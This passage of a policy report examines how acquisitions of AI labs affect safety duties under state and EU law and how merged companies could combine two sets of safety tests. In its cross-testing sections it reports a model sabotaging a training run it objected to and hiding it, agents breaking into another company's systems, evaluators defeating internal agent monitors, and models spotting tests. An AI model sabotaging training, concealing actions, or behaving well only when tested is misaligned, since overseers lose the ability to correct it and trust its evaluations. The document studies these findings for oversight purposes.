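Few governments have as much leverage over a deal as Germany has with Cohere or the United States has with G42, so a new owner's obligations usually depend on general law and on what the companies have promised. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws on how developers of the largest models manage severe risks. The duties in these laws apply to whoever develops the model, so a sale does not cancel them. But none of the four laws requires a new owner to get permission before rewriting the safety framework it acquires.

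### California's revenue test

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the act's text, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or started to. It counts as a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it.

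Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. Only large frontier developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessors, security for model weights and the company's internal governance. It deals with catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

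Suppose a lab that has trained a frontier model had $50 million of revenue in 2026. On July 1, 2027, a group with $600 million of revenue in 2026 buys the lab and keeps it as a subsidiary. The group is now the lab's affiliate, and their combined 2026 revenue was $650 million. On the most natural reading, the lab becomes a large frontier developer on the day of the purchase.

| Duty | Before the purchase | From July 1, 2027 |
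|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report with each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical incidents within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a framework and comply with it | No | At once |
| Give safety staff an anonymous internal channel | No | At once |
| Add risk assessments and results to model reports | No | With the next new or substantially modified model |
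| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Publish a changed framework, with a justification | No | Within 30 days of a material change |
| Civil penalties for breaking the transparency rules | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The Act gives newly large developers no grace period, so the lab would need a framework ready to publish when the deal closes. Its lawyers might argue that the group was not an affiliate in 2026, so the group's revenue for that year should not count. In that case the extra duties would probably begin on January 1, 2028. The argument seems weak because the definition first identifies the developer's affiliates and then counts their past revenue, but the Act does not rule it out. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on putting the law into practice, lists the question of which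 companies to cover among the early choices that will shape the law for years. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and could propose a clear starting date for labs that are acquired.

Ownership matters more under this law than its sponsors first intended. An earlier version set the revenue threshold at $100 million and would have required independent audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Legislators raised the threshold to $500 million and dropped the audits. Whether the law requires a framework from a lab with revenue between those two figures now depends on its owner's revenue.

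The same test can also end a lab's duties. If the group later sold the lab to investors with little revenue, the lab could fall below $500 million in revenue and abandon its framework while still running the same model. For xAI, the test probably gave the same result before and after the SpaceX deal, because Musk controlled both companies, which already made them affiliates.

A buyer might also avoid the duties by purchasing the weights without the company. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by who trained the model and how much computing power they used. A company that bought finished weights and fine-tuned them lightly might not qualify as a frontier developer, even if it ran the model for millions of people. This would not work in a full merger, since the surviving company usually takes on the obligations of the one it absorbs.

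An owner that keeps the company but dislikes its framework can change the framework. The 30-day rule covers changes like xAI's removal of its two numerical limits in June 2026, but the state does not approve the new text, and the Act sets no standard for the justification. Until the company changes its framework, it must comply with the existing one, and the Attorney General can sue if it does not. The maximum penalty is tiny compared with the prices in this market; SpaceX, for example, valued xAI at 250,000 times that amount.

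Having to explain the change publicly may be a stronger restraint. An owner that removes a safeguard has to give a reason that employees and journalists can check, although a vague reason would be harder to challenge. A materially false statement about how the owner manages catastrophic risk is a separate violation.

### Naming the owners in New York and Illinois

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same computing power and revenue tests as California's law, so the lab in the example would become a large developer there too. Penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation.

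New York also requires large frontier developers to disclose their owners. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. They must renew the statement every two years, whenever ownership of the model is transferred, and whenever the information in the statement changes materially. A sale of the company's shares would normally count as a material change, even if the same subsidiary still owned the model. A developer without a current statement can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

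How much ownership information the statement must disclose depends on the buyer. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who holds a stake of at least 5 percent or held one in the previous five years. If the parent is publicly traded, the statement need only list those who own at least half of the developer. When a listed company buys a lab, the lab's statement could therefore go from a long list of investors to little more than the buyer's name.

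A license-and-hire deal might barely change the statement, because the lab still owns its model and has the same shareholders. The clearest change could be to the contact details, if the people officials were supposed to call now work for the buyer.

The New York office receives this information but cannot block a sale. It can write rules that require further reports to promote safety and transparency. It could probably use that power to ask a new owner which safety staff and tests it plans to keep, without a new law.

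Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The framework duty and the audits both start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer that first qualifies as large after they start has 90 days before the audit duty begins. If the purchase in the example closed on July 1, 2028, the audit duty would begin on September 29.

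An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would have required an auditor to examine whether the developer had given senior staff the power to carry out its safety duties. This would be useful after a merger, when an auditor might find that a safety officer still had the title but could no longer delay a launch. California has since also created a state-recognised framework for AI audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

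### The provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act places its duties on the provider of a model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines describes the provider as whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A lab that becomes a subsidiary and keeps selling its own models is still their provider. If the buyer develops the next model and releases it under its own brand, the buyer is that model's provider. It is less clear who the provider is when a buyer only puts its own name on a model already on sale, and a careful buyer would assume it had taken on the duties.

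For the most advanced models, those duties include testing for and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach their duties. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a large company can be fined much more than under the American state laws.

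A company that modifies another firm's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the modifier would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁵. For a modifier that can't find out or estimate the original figure, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives fixed thresholds. The threshold for the most advanced models is a third of 10²⁵ operations. A modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for its own changes, and the original provider may still have duties of its own, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes.

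This test does not apply to the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that further training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computing power it takes. The legal form of a deal can therefore change who is responsible for identical work. For example, a technology company might license a lab's model, hire most of the lab's staff and have them train the model further with a quarter of the original computing power. The company would normally not have a provider's duties. If it had instead bought the lab and done the same training there, the lab would still have all of those duties for the resulting model.

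The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Commission assesses each case separately. It might look behind an arrangement designed to avoid the threshold.

Many providers also sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which makes it easier to prove that they comply with the Act. A developer that signs the safety chapter commits to creating, implementing and updating a safety framework, according to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu. Someone with authority to bind the provider must sign the form. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the code contains no rule for acquisitions, but allows any signatory to withdraw at any time.

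If the company that signed a commitment still exists as a subsidiary, it presumably remains bound. The signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes both Cohere and Aleph Alpha, so their merger should cause little difficulty whichever company survives. xAI is listed as having signed the safety chapter, but SpaceX is not on the list, so a model that SpaceX developed itself would not obviously be covered by xAI's commitment.

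A buyer that had refused to sign would be a harder case. Meta, for example, is not on the list of signatories. If it absorbed a signatory and released the lab's next model under its own name, it could decline to adopt the lab's signature or withdraw it. Meta would still have to obey the AI Act, but it would need to show by other means that its measures were adequate, and it might receive more requests for information.

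### Inflection and the White House accord

A purely voluntary promise may carry no legal duty, and it can mean little once the staff have left. Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi, is an example. Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, helped start the company in 2022. In March 2024 Microsoft hired him, his cofounder Karén Simonyan and most of their colleagues, and licensed Inflection's models. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million. Inflection kept its name and its models, and found a new chief executive.

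Two months later, Inflection signed the Seoul commitments, which gave it until the next summit, in February 2025, to publish a safety framework. Inflection is not among the twelve developers whose frameworks METR compared at the end of 2025.

A fairly innocent explanation is that Inflection had less need for a framework about extreme abilities after its new management turned to serving businesses and stopped trying to build the most advanced models. Microsoft had also signed at Seoul and did publish a framework, which covered the former Inflection staff in their new jobs. But that framework would not have required Microsoft to investigate on Inflection's behalf if one of Inflection's older models had turned out to be dangerous.

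Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that the deal counted as a merger. Microsoft had not bought the company, but the authority considered the team, its know-how and the licence enough. This meant that a buyer could not avoid merger review merely by hiring people instead of buying shares. The authority cleared the deal without a full investigation because it concluded that Inflection had been too weak a competitor for the deal to harm competition in chatbots or the models behind them.

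When the UK's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff, it did not examine what would happen to Inflection's safety promises, because its legal task was only to decide whether the deal would harm competition. A competition authority could in principle treat safety as part of a product's quality, and object to a merger that removed a company that competed by being more careful. That objection would have been hard to support in Inflection's case, because it had few British users.

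The newest voluntary promises in the United States are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). Developers signed it with President Trump on September 29, 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. WilmerHale describes the executives' meeting with Trump at that time as an endorsement of self-regulation over government oversight. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

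SpaceX made this promise itself, whereas xAI had signed the EU code. The parent's promise is more useful in an internal reorganisation, because SpaceX can't escape it by moving xAI's engineers to another subsidiary. It would be of little use if SpaceX sold the AI business to a company outside the accord. The White House plans to set minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and could still ask each signatory to make any buyer of its AI business accept the same terms.

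### Drugs, reactors and WhatsApp

Other industries have rules for this situation. When one company sells an approved medicine to another, US regulation 21 CFR 314.72 requires both to write to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The seller must confirm that it has transferred all its rights to the drug application, and the buyer must commit to the "agreements, promises, and conditions" that the seller made in it. The buyer must also state that it has a complete copy of the approved application and the required records, or ask the FDA for a copy.

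The FDA does not have to approve the buyer, but the buyer takes on the seller's promises from the start and needs the agency's approval before making major changes. For AI, a similar rule could require the new owner to adopt the lab's framework on the day of the sale and confirm that it holds the test records. The records requirement might be particularly valuable, since a buyer can lose the knowledge of how a lab ran its tests without deciding to abandon those tests.

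Nuclear power has a stricter rule. Under 10 CFR 50.80, nobody may transfer a reactor licence without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's written consent. This includes indirect transfers, so a company that buys the owner of a power station also needs consent. It must show that it has the technical skill and the money to run the plant. Merging US railroads must also explain in advance how they will combine their operations safely.

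The nuclear rule would be difficult to copy directly, because American AI developers do not need a licence to train or release a model and so have no licence to transfer. A government would have to either create such a licence or require its consent for the sale of any lab above a certain size. Requiring consent would be simpler, but officials would need enough expertise to judge whether a buyer was competent to run the lab's safety tests. Staff may also leave while officials decide.

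The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has applied a similar idea to privacy without a special rule for mergers. In February 2014, Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp, which had promised to collect little data and not to use it for advertising. Facebook's policies were looser. That April, Jessica Rich, who led the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told both companies in a letter that WhatsApp's promises would continue to apply after the sale. If WhatsApp broke them, both companies could be violating the ban on unfair or deceptive practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act. The companies would need users' express consent to use existing data in a way that materially contradicted the promises.

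Part of this reasoning clearly extends to safety, because a framework is a public statement about how a company behaves. If a buyer left the lab's framework online but stopped running the tests, the buyer would be making a false claim, and the FTC could act if the claim was likely to affect customers' choices. A hospital that had chosen a model because of its published safety tests, for example, would have a reasonable complaint.

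The duty to keep a promise after a deal is harder to apply to AI safety commitments. WhatsApp's users had already handed over their data because of what the company told them, and they could not take it back. Most chatbot users have given up nothing comparable in return for a promise to test whether the chatbot could help with biological weapons. Companies also usually state in their safety frameworks that they may revise them, so customers have less reason to expect a particular test to continue.

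Consent also fits safety commitments poorly. A WhatsApp user can agree to let Facebook use her phone number, but a chatbot user can't agree on everyone else's behalf that the company may stop checking whether its model helps people make pathogens. The FTC's approach would therefore stop a buyer from lying about a safety framework, but probably not from openly replacing one.

Even for privacy, the letter had limited effect. In 2016 WhatsApp began sharing users' phone numbers with Facebook. It gave existing users 30 days to opt out of having the data used for advertising, which is weaker than asking for express consent. The FTC did not bring a case over that change. The European Commission fined Facebook €110 million in 2017, but the fine was for giving misleading information during the merger review about matching user accounts.

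### Safeguards that limit the owner

Some AI developers have tried to protect their safety commitments by limiting what an owner can do. OpenAI's arrangement dates from its conversion into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. A nonprofit controlled the business, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have challenged the conversion. They agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI accepted several conditions.

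The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the business. When those directors make safety and security decisions, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee stayed with the nonprofit and can order safeguards, including stopping a model's release. OpenAI also agreed to give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes.

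These terms would survive many kinds of deal. An investor could buy most of OpenAI's shares and still not control its board or the committee. If OpenAI bought another lab, the committee could presumably review that lab's models too. Unlike customers or employees, the attorneys general have the authority to enforce the terms, but they would first need to learn about a breach, and neither office specialises in testing AI models.

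The conditions would not help much against a license-and-hire deal. If OpenAI's staff had followed Altman to Microsoft in November 2023, a committee like this one would have kept its authority over OpenAI's releases but would have had none over what those people built at Microsoft.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. A buyer of ordinary shares therefore couldn't take over the board and rewrite the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a company's owner normally could.

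When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it explained that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company wanted a way to correct the arrangement if it went wrong, which was sensible for an untested structure. But a buyer offering a high enough price might persuade shareholders to make such a change.

The founders' voting majority is a second obstacle to a takeover. Fortune reported from the company's October 2026 filing that they lose it if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but the company can amend it, and a merger agreement might also cancel or convert the shares through which the trust elects directors. The trust is therefore probably most vulnerable if the founders leave or decide to sell.

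## How two sets of safety tests and limits can be combined

Even when the law or a contract settles who is bound by a framework, somebody still has to test the next model and decide whether it has failed. No merged AI developer appears to have published an account of how it combined two sets of tests. The closest thing to a trial of this was in the summer of 2025, when two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, each ran their own safety tests on the other's models.

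### The 2025 exchange

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models. Each lab relaxed some of the safeguards that operate outside its models, because they would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists its report under August 2025, the same month OpenAI published its own. Both companies have released several generations of models since then.

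Four of OpenAI's tests illustrate the results and how hard they were to compare. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get a model past its safeguards. Scheming here means acting against instructions or lying about it afterwards.

| Test | What the testers did | Result | Obstacle to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret password | Hid a password in the model's instructions, then tried to extract it | Both Claude models and o3 scored a perfect 1.000 | The test was too easy to separate them |
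| Jailbreaks | Asked 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised versions | Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini | Most of the gap came from errors by the AI grader |
| Factual questions | Asked for facts without letting the model search the web | Claude refused up to 70 percent; o3 and o4-mini refused far less but made more errors | Developers may have trained the models to rely on searching |
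| Scheming | Ran 13 scenarios 100 times each | Almost no difference between the two companies | Almost all the scenarios were developed against OpenAI's smaller models |

On the scheming test, every model averaged below 25 percent, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*

The refusal figures show that a developer's preferred model can depend on how it scores a test. On one set of short factual questions, Claude's refusal rate ranged from 33 percent for history to 81 percent for Sonnet 4 on music. Refusing kept Claude's errors low, while o3 answered more questions and so got more right and more wrong. The ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models. A developer that limited wrong answers would have preferred Claude, while one that required a minimum number of right answers would have preferred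 o3.

Other differences came from how the companies build their products. In one test, the model had to act as a maths tutor without giving away the answers. When OpenAI put this rule in a "developer message", a separate channel for instructions, o3 scored above 0.98. Claude had no such channel, so OpenAI left those results out of the comparison. This was fair to Claude but excluded a safeguard that OpenAI's customers could use. A merged company would have to decide which setup its pass mark applied to.

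VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4. Anthropic was more worried about GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which gave simulated users detailed help with drugs, bioweapons and terrorist attacks. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* adds that o3 often refused even fairly harmless requests. So each lab found a high refusal rate in at least one of the other's models, but the labs had asked different questions.

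Both labs advised caution in interpreting the results. OpenAI knew its own models much better than Anthropic's and had made only small adjustments to its tests. Anthropic left out o3-pro because it did not work with the interface that Anthropic's tools supported best. Both labs had also written scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, so the results do not show how often it happens in ordinary use. Still, Anthropic argued that labs should compare findings because no single team can think of every useful test.

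Rivals can also withdraw this kind of access. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general use of Claude that August, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations, but did not make clear whether OpenAI would qualify. Two months earlier, it had withdrawn most Claude access from the coding tool Windsurf after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company. A lab that uses a competitor's model in its safety tests, for example as a grader, could lose that model as soon as a deal is reported.

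### Cross-testing in 2026

Later testing has covered more developers. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations run on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and two Chinese labs. The paper's contributors included researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. In one scenario, an AI agent at a lab has objected to a training run, but its team has decided to go ahead. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the run in 19 of 20 trials and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, secretly interfered once. The other ten models never did in 200 trials.

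Lynch and colleagues warn against reading these results as a ranking. They developed the scenario by trying versions of it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody had found the version that would lead it to sabotage the run. Each model also had only 20 trials. By the statistical method they used, a model that never sabotaged the run could still have a true rate of up to about 16 percent.

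Outside evaluators have begun working inside AI labs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two visits by METR. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The evaluators could not query the model involved. In a merger, an evaluator that had worked inside both labs could be very useful, because it would know how each one applies its rules in practice.

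### Joining two evaluation regimes

The companies first have to make a single list of every risk that either of them tracks. Suppose Amazon bought Magic, a small developer of coding models. In the versions of their safety policies that METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Magic's policy covers autonomous replication (a model copying itself to other servers and keeping itself running), but Amazon's does not. If the combined company adopted Amazon's list, Magic's work on that risk would end without anyone having decided that the risk was unimportant. Even a combined list can have gaps. Stelling and colleagues scored most developers near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet, so two companies may well have overlooked the same danger.

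Matching the capability thresholds is harder. OpenAI and Microsoft both use the labels High and Critical for biological weapons, but define them differently. The table applies both sets of definitions to four imaginary models. It uses OpenAI's wording, which was still in use in November 2026, and the Microsoft wording that METR quoted in December 2025.

| What the model can do | OpenAI | Microsoft |
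|---|---|---|
| Help someone with a science degree make a known pathogen | High | High |
| Make this much easier for someone with no training | High | Critical |
| Help an expert develop a new threat that is not highly dangerous | Neither level | High |
| Make a known, regulated pathogen with lab equipment and no human help | Critical | Probably Critical, since no skill is needed |

A company that matched the labels would treat the second model inconsistently. OpenAI requires safeguards during development only at Critical, so the model would need them under Microsoft's rating but not under OpenAI's. The baselines also differ. OpenAI's is fixed at 2021, while Microsoft's shifts as more information becomes public, because its lowest level includes models that give only public information. It would be safer to list the abilities themselves, as in the left-hand column, and apply the stricter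 of the two companies' responses to each.

Some thresholds depend on what competitors have released. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to other companies' models. After a merger, the former competitor's models belong to the company. If the company still includes them in the baseline, it can justify a dangerous release by pointing to an earlier one of its own.

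The two companies may also differ in how hard their testers try to draw out a model's abilities or break its safeguards. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 included results from campaigns of 200 attempts by an automated attacker that learned as it went. If a model's safeguards fail on 1 attempt in 100, the model fails 1 percent of tests that allow a single attempt, but about 87 percent of tests that allow 200 independent attempts (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). An attacker that learns would probably succeed more often. The model would therefore meet a 5 percent limit only in the single-attempt tests, so the companies have to agree on the number of attempts, the tools and the time before they agree on a pass mark.

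The next step is to rerun old models from both companies on both sets of tests. The testers should check whether the tests lead to the same decisions, since the scores may be on different scales. They should also write new attacks for each model. For one of its 2025 tests, OpenAI replayed conversations that human testers had found by probing particular OpenAI models. Claude did better than o3, which OpenAI had expected because the attacks targeted its own models. If a merged lab only ran each company's existing tests on the other's models, both companies' models would probably look safer than they were.

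Old models are good for measuring false alarms, because a model that millions of people have used for a year without serious harm was probably acceptable. They are less useful for finding out what a test misses, since few of them were dangerous. Hacking now has at least one dangerous example, Astra, which OpenAI has rated as Critical. If a partner's hacking tests did not flag Astra, the partner would have to improve them or explain why it disagreed with OpenAI's rating.

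Finally, the company has to decide who can declare that a threshold has been crossed. Stelling and colleagues found that existing frameworks did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto, so a merger may combine two companies that have never settled the question. Charnock and colleagues recommend making one senior safety employee accountable for responding to outside evaluators' findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

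One workable rule for a merged company would let the head of either former safety team declare that a model has crossed a limit, and let only the oversight body reverse that decision. Product managers would dislike this, because people who had never worked on their model could stop its release. But if only the buyer's safety head could make that decision, the other lab's tests would be merely advisory.

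### Acting on either test or on both

Once both sets of tests are running, they will sometimes disagree. The company can act when either one flags a model, or only when both do. Suppose, for illustration, that each set catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones, and that their errors are independent. Acting when either set flags a model would catch 96 percent of dangerous models but wrongly flag 19 percent of safe ones. Acting only when both do would catch 64 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 1 percent of safe ones.

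If the company acts on either flag, a dangerous model gets through only when both tests miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time, so the company catches 96 percent. A safe model avoids both flags 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the time, so the company wrongly flags 19 percent. If it requires both flags, it catches 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of safe ones. For 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous, the results are as follows.

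| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Safe models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one test alone | 80 | 20 | 90 |
| Act if either test flags | 96 | 4 | 171 |
| Act only if both flag | 64 | 36 | 9 |

If the company acts on either flag, it catches 16 more dangerous models than with one test but holds up 81 more safe ones. That is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is more than about five times as bad as delaying a safe one. If only 10 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, a miss would have to be about 56 times as bad. Missing a model that helps someone make a pathogen could easily be that bad, so the company could reasonably act on either flag for weapons. It could require both flags for minor faults, such as occasional rudeness, which don't meet that threshold.

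The combined developer could also treat a flag as a reason to investigate rather than to stop. Suppose every model flagged by either of the first two tests goes through a slower third test, which catches 95 percent of dangerous models, wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones, and makes errors independent of the other two. Stopping only the models that the third test also flags would catch about 91 percent of dangerous models and wrongly stop about 2 percent of safe ones. However, the third test takes time, which is likely to be in short supply just before a launch.

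These figures all assume that the tests' errors are independent, but real tests often make errors on the same models. If half of the dangerous models that one test misses are also missed by the other, 10 percent get past both tests instead of 4 percent, and acting when either test flags a model catches 90 percent. If the tests miss exactly the same models, acting on either flag catches 80 percent, no more than one test alone. The false alarm rate also falls, from 19 percent to 15 percent if half of the false alarms coincide and to 10 percent if all of them do.

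Two labs' tests can share errors if they use the same AI grader, which makes the same mistakes in both. They can also share errors if a model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, in which case a second test may add very little evidence. In OpenAI's 2025 scenarios, both o3 and Claude Opus 4 sometimes identified the scenario as a test.

After a merger, the two tests' errors are likely to overlap more over time, as the teams adopt the same tools and learn from each other. Managers would then see fewer false alarms and might conclude that the tests had improved, when the second test was actually catching less of what the first had missed. They can check for overlap by running both tests on old models. If each test wrongly flags 10 percent of safe models and the errors are independent, both should wrongly flag the same model only 1 percent of the time. A figure of 5 percent would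 mean that half of each test's false alarms coincide. Keeping the teams separate also helps. According to NIST, when the American and British AI safety institutes examined OpenAI's o1 in 2024, they ran separate but complementary tests and shared their findings with OpenAI before release.

### Red lines and publication

The combined company faces a similar choice about red lines and disclosure practices, but has no test results to base that choice on. It can keep the stricter rule, keep the buyer's rule, or let each product keep its own.

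A combined company that keeps the stricter red line loses business. If a lab that refuses work on autonomous weapons merged with a developer that had signed a contract allowing it, the combined company would have to renegotiate the contract or give it up. Its leaders might not keep the red line for long. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military applications but gradually reversed their bans between 2024 and 2026.

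Keeping the stricter disclosure practice takes staff time, may delay a launch and gives critics more material. Length is a poor guide to which practice is stricter. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 is 153 pages long and OpenAI's for GPT-5 is 60, but a short document with clear limits could be easier to check than a long one without them. Comparing the two companies' rules clause by clause therefore makes more sense than choosing the better document. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve developers on every criterion would score 54 percent, while the best single framework scored 34 percent. Combining the best practices of only two companies would bring a smaller improvement, but each company probably does something better than the other.

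Keeping the buyer's rules takes little time or money, and staff know from the first day what applies. It makes sense when the buyer's rules are stricter. Otherwise, the acquired lab's promises end with the deal, and employees who joined because of them may leave. Outsiders may also be unable to compare new models with old ones, for example if the lab had published numerical limits, as xAI once did, and the buyer publishes none. The company could reduce this problem by publishing both sets of results for one release, but this would require an extra round of testing.

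Separate rules for each product let the company keep its promises to existing customers, but it has to pay for two sets of reviewers and reports. If both products run on the same model, a customer turned away from one can buy the other, so the stricter red line protects the product's reputation more than the public. Readers would also get two system cards based on different tests and might not be able to tell which product was more dangerous. Separate rules work best when the products use different models.

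### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Merging developers would have less to reconcile if they already used the same tests. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that could move the industry towards shared tests. Hassabis first proposed it as a self-regulator modelled on FINRA, which oversees American brokerages (Digital Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies initially wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). They now hope to launch the body without the government by early 2027.

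The authority would write voluntary standards for safety and security, support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and decide what qualifications auditors need, according to Now Finance's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*. It would also decide which models count as frontier models. In September the companies were still discussing who could join and whether the authority would test models itself. Its enforcement powers had not been set out, according to Stan.

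Common standards would make several of the steps above easier. Two members that already made the same number of attempts to break a model's safeguards could compare results directly. If they defined an incident the same way, they could combine their records, and an auditor qualified to examine one could examine the other. OpenAI similarly concluded from the 2025 exchange that more standardised testing tools would make the next one easier. But the reported plans do not cover red lines or who inside a company may stop a release, and a voluntary standard would not help if the buyer was not a member.

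Too much agreement on tests is also a risk, because a second developer's result would add nothing if every developer used the same test. The authority could avoid much of this risk by standardising how developers report their tests and how hard testers try, while letting each developer write its own questions.

FINRA has more power than the planned authority would. The SEC supervises it, and most brokerages that deal with the public have to join. Members must also apply for approval of mergers and changes of control. A similar rule would let the authority ask two merging AI developers how they planned to combine their tests, but the reported plan does not include one.

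The main legal objection is that competitors would be agreeing on how to run their businesses. Yildirim reports that some legal experts think a coordinated pause would restrict output in breach of the Sherman Act. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because the combination could shield them from new competitors. Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, called the plan "a cartel by another name". He is right that large companies could write standards that small ones cannot afford to meet, but he also has a commercial interest. Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere's framework their lowest score, 8 percent, so Cohere might have to do a lot to meet a common standard.

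OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, does not expect to need an exemption. He points out that airlines may already share sensitive information for safety, and that the Obama administration said companies could share information to defend against cyberattacks. In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would give AI developers an explicit exemption for work on security risks.

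The legal objection is much stronger against an agreement to delay releases than against a shared way of counting successful attacks, which leaves each company free to decide what to sell and when. The same distinction applies to two developers planning a merger, because they remain competitors until the deal closes. They could reduce the legal risk by giving their tests and results to an outside evaluator, which could run the old models and report where the two sets of tests gave different results, without showing either company the other's plans.

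## Railroad mergers and the safety integration plan

Before merging, AI developers can choose whether to plan how they will join their safety systems, but large American railroads have had to submit a safety integration plan since 2002. The plan shows how they will join their operations safely, and federal inspectors must approve it. Regulators wrote this rule after Union Pacific merged with Southern Pacific in 1996 and eleven people died in accidents on the combined railroad the next year.

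### The accidents of 1997

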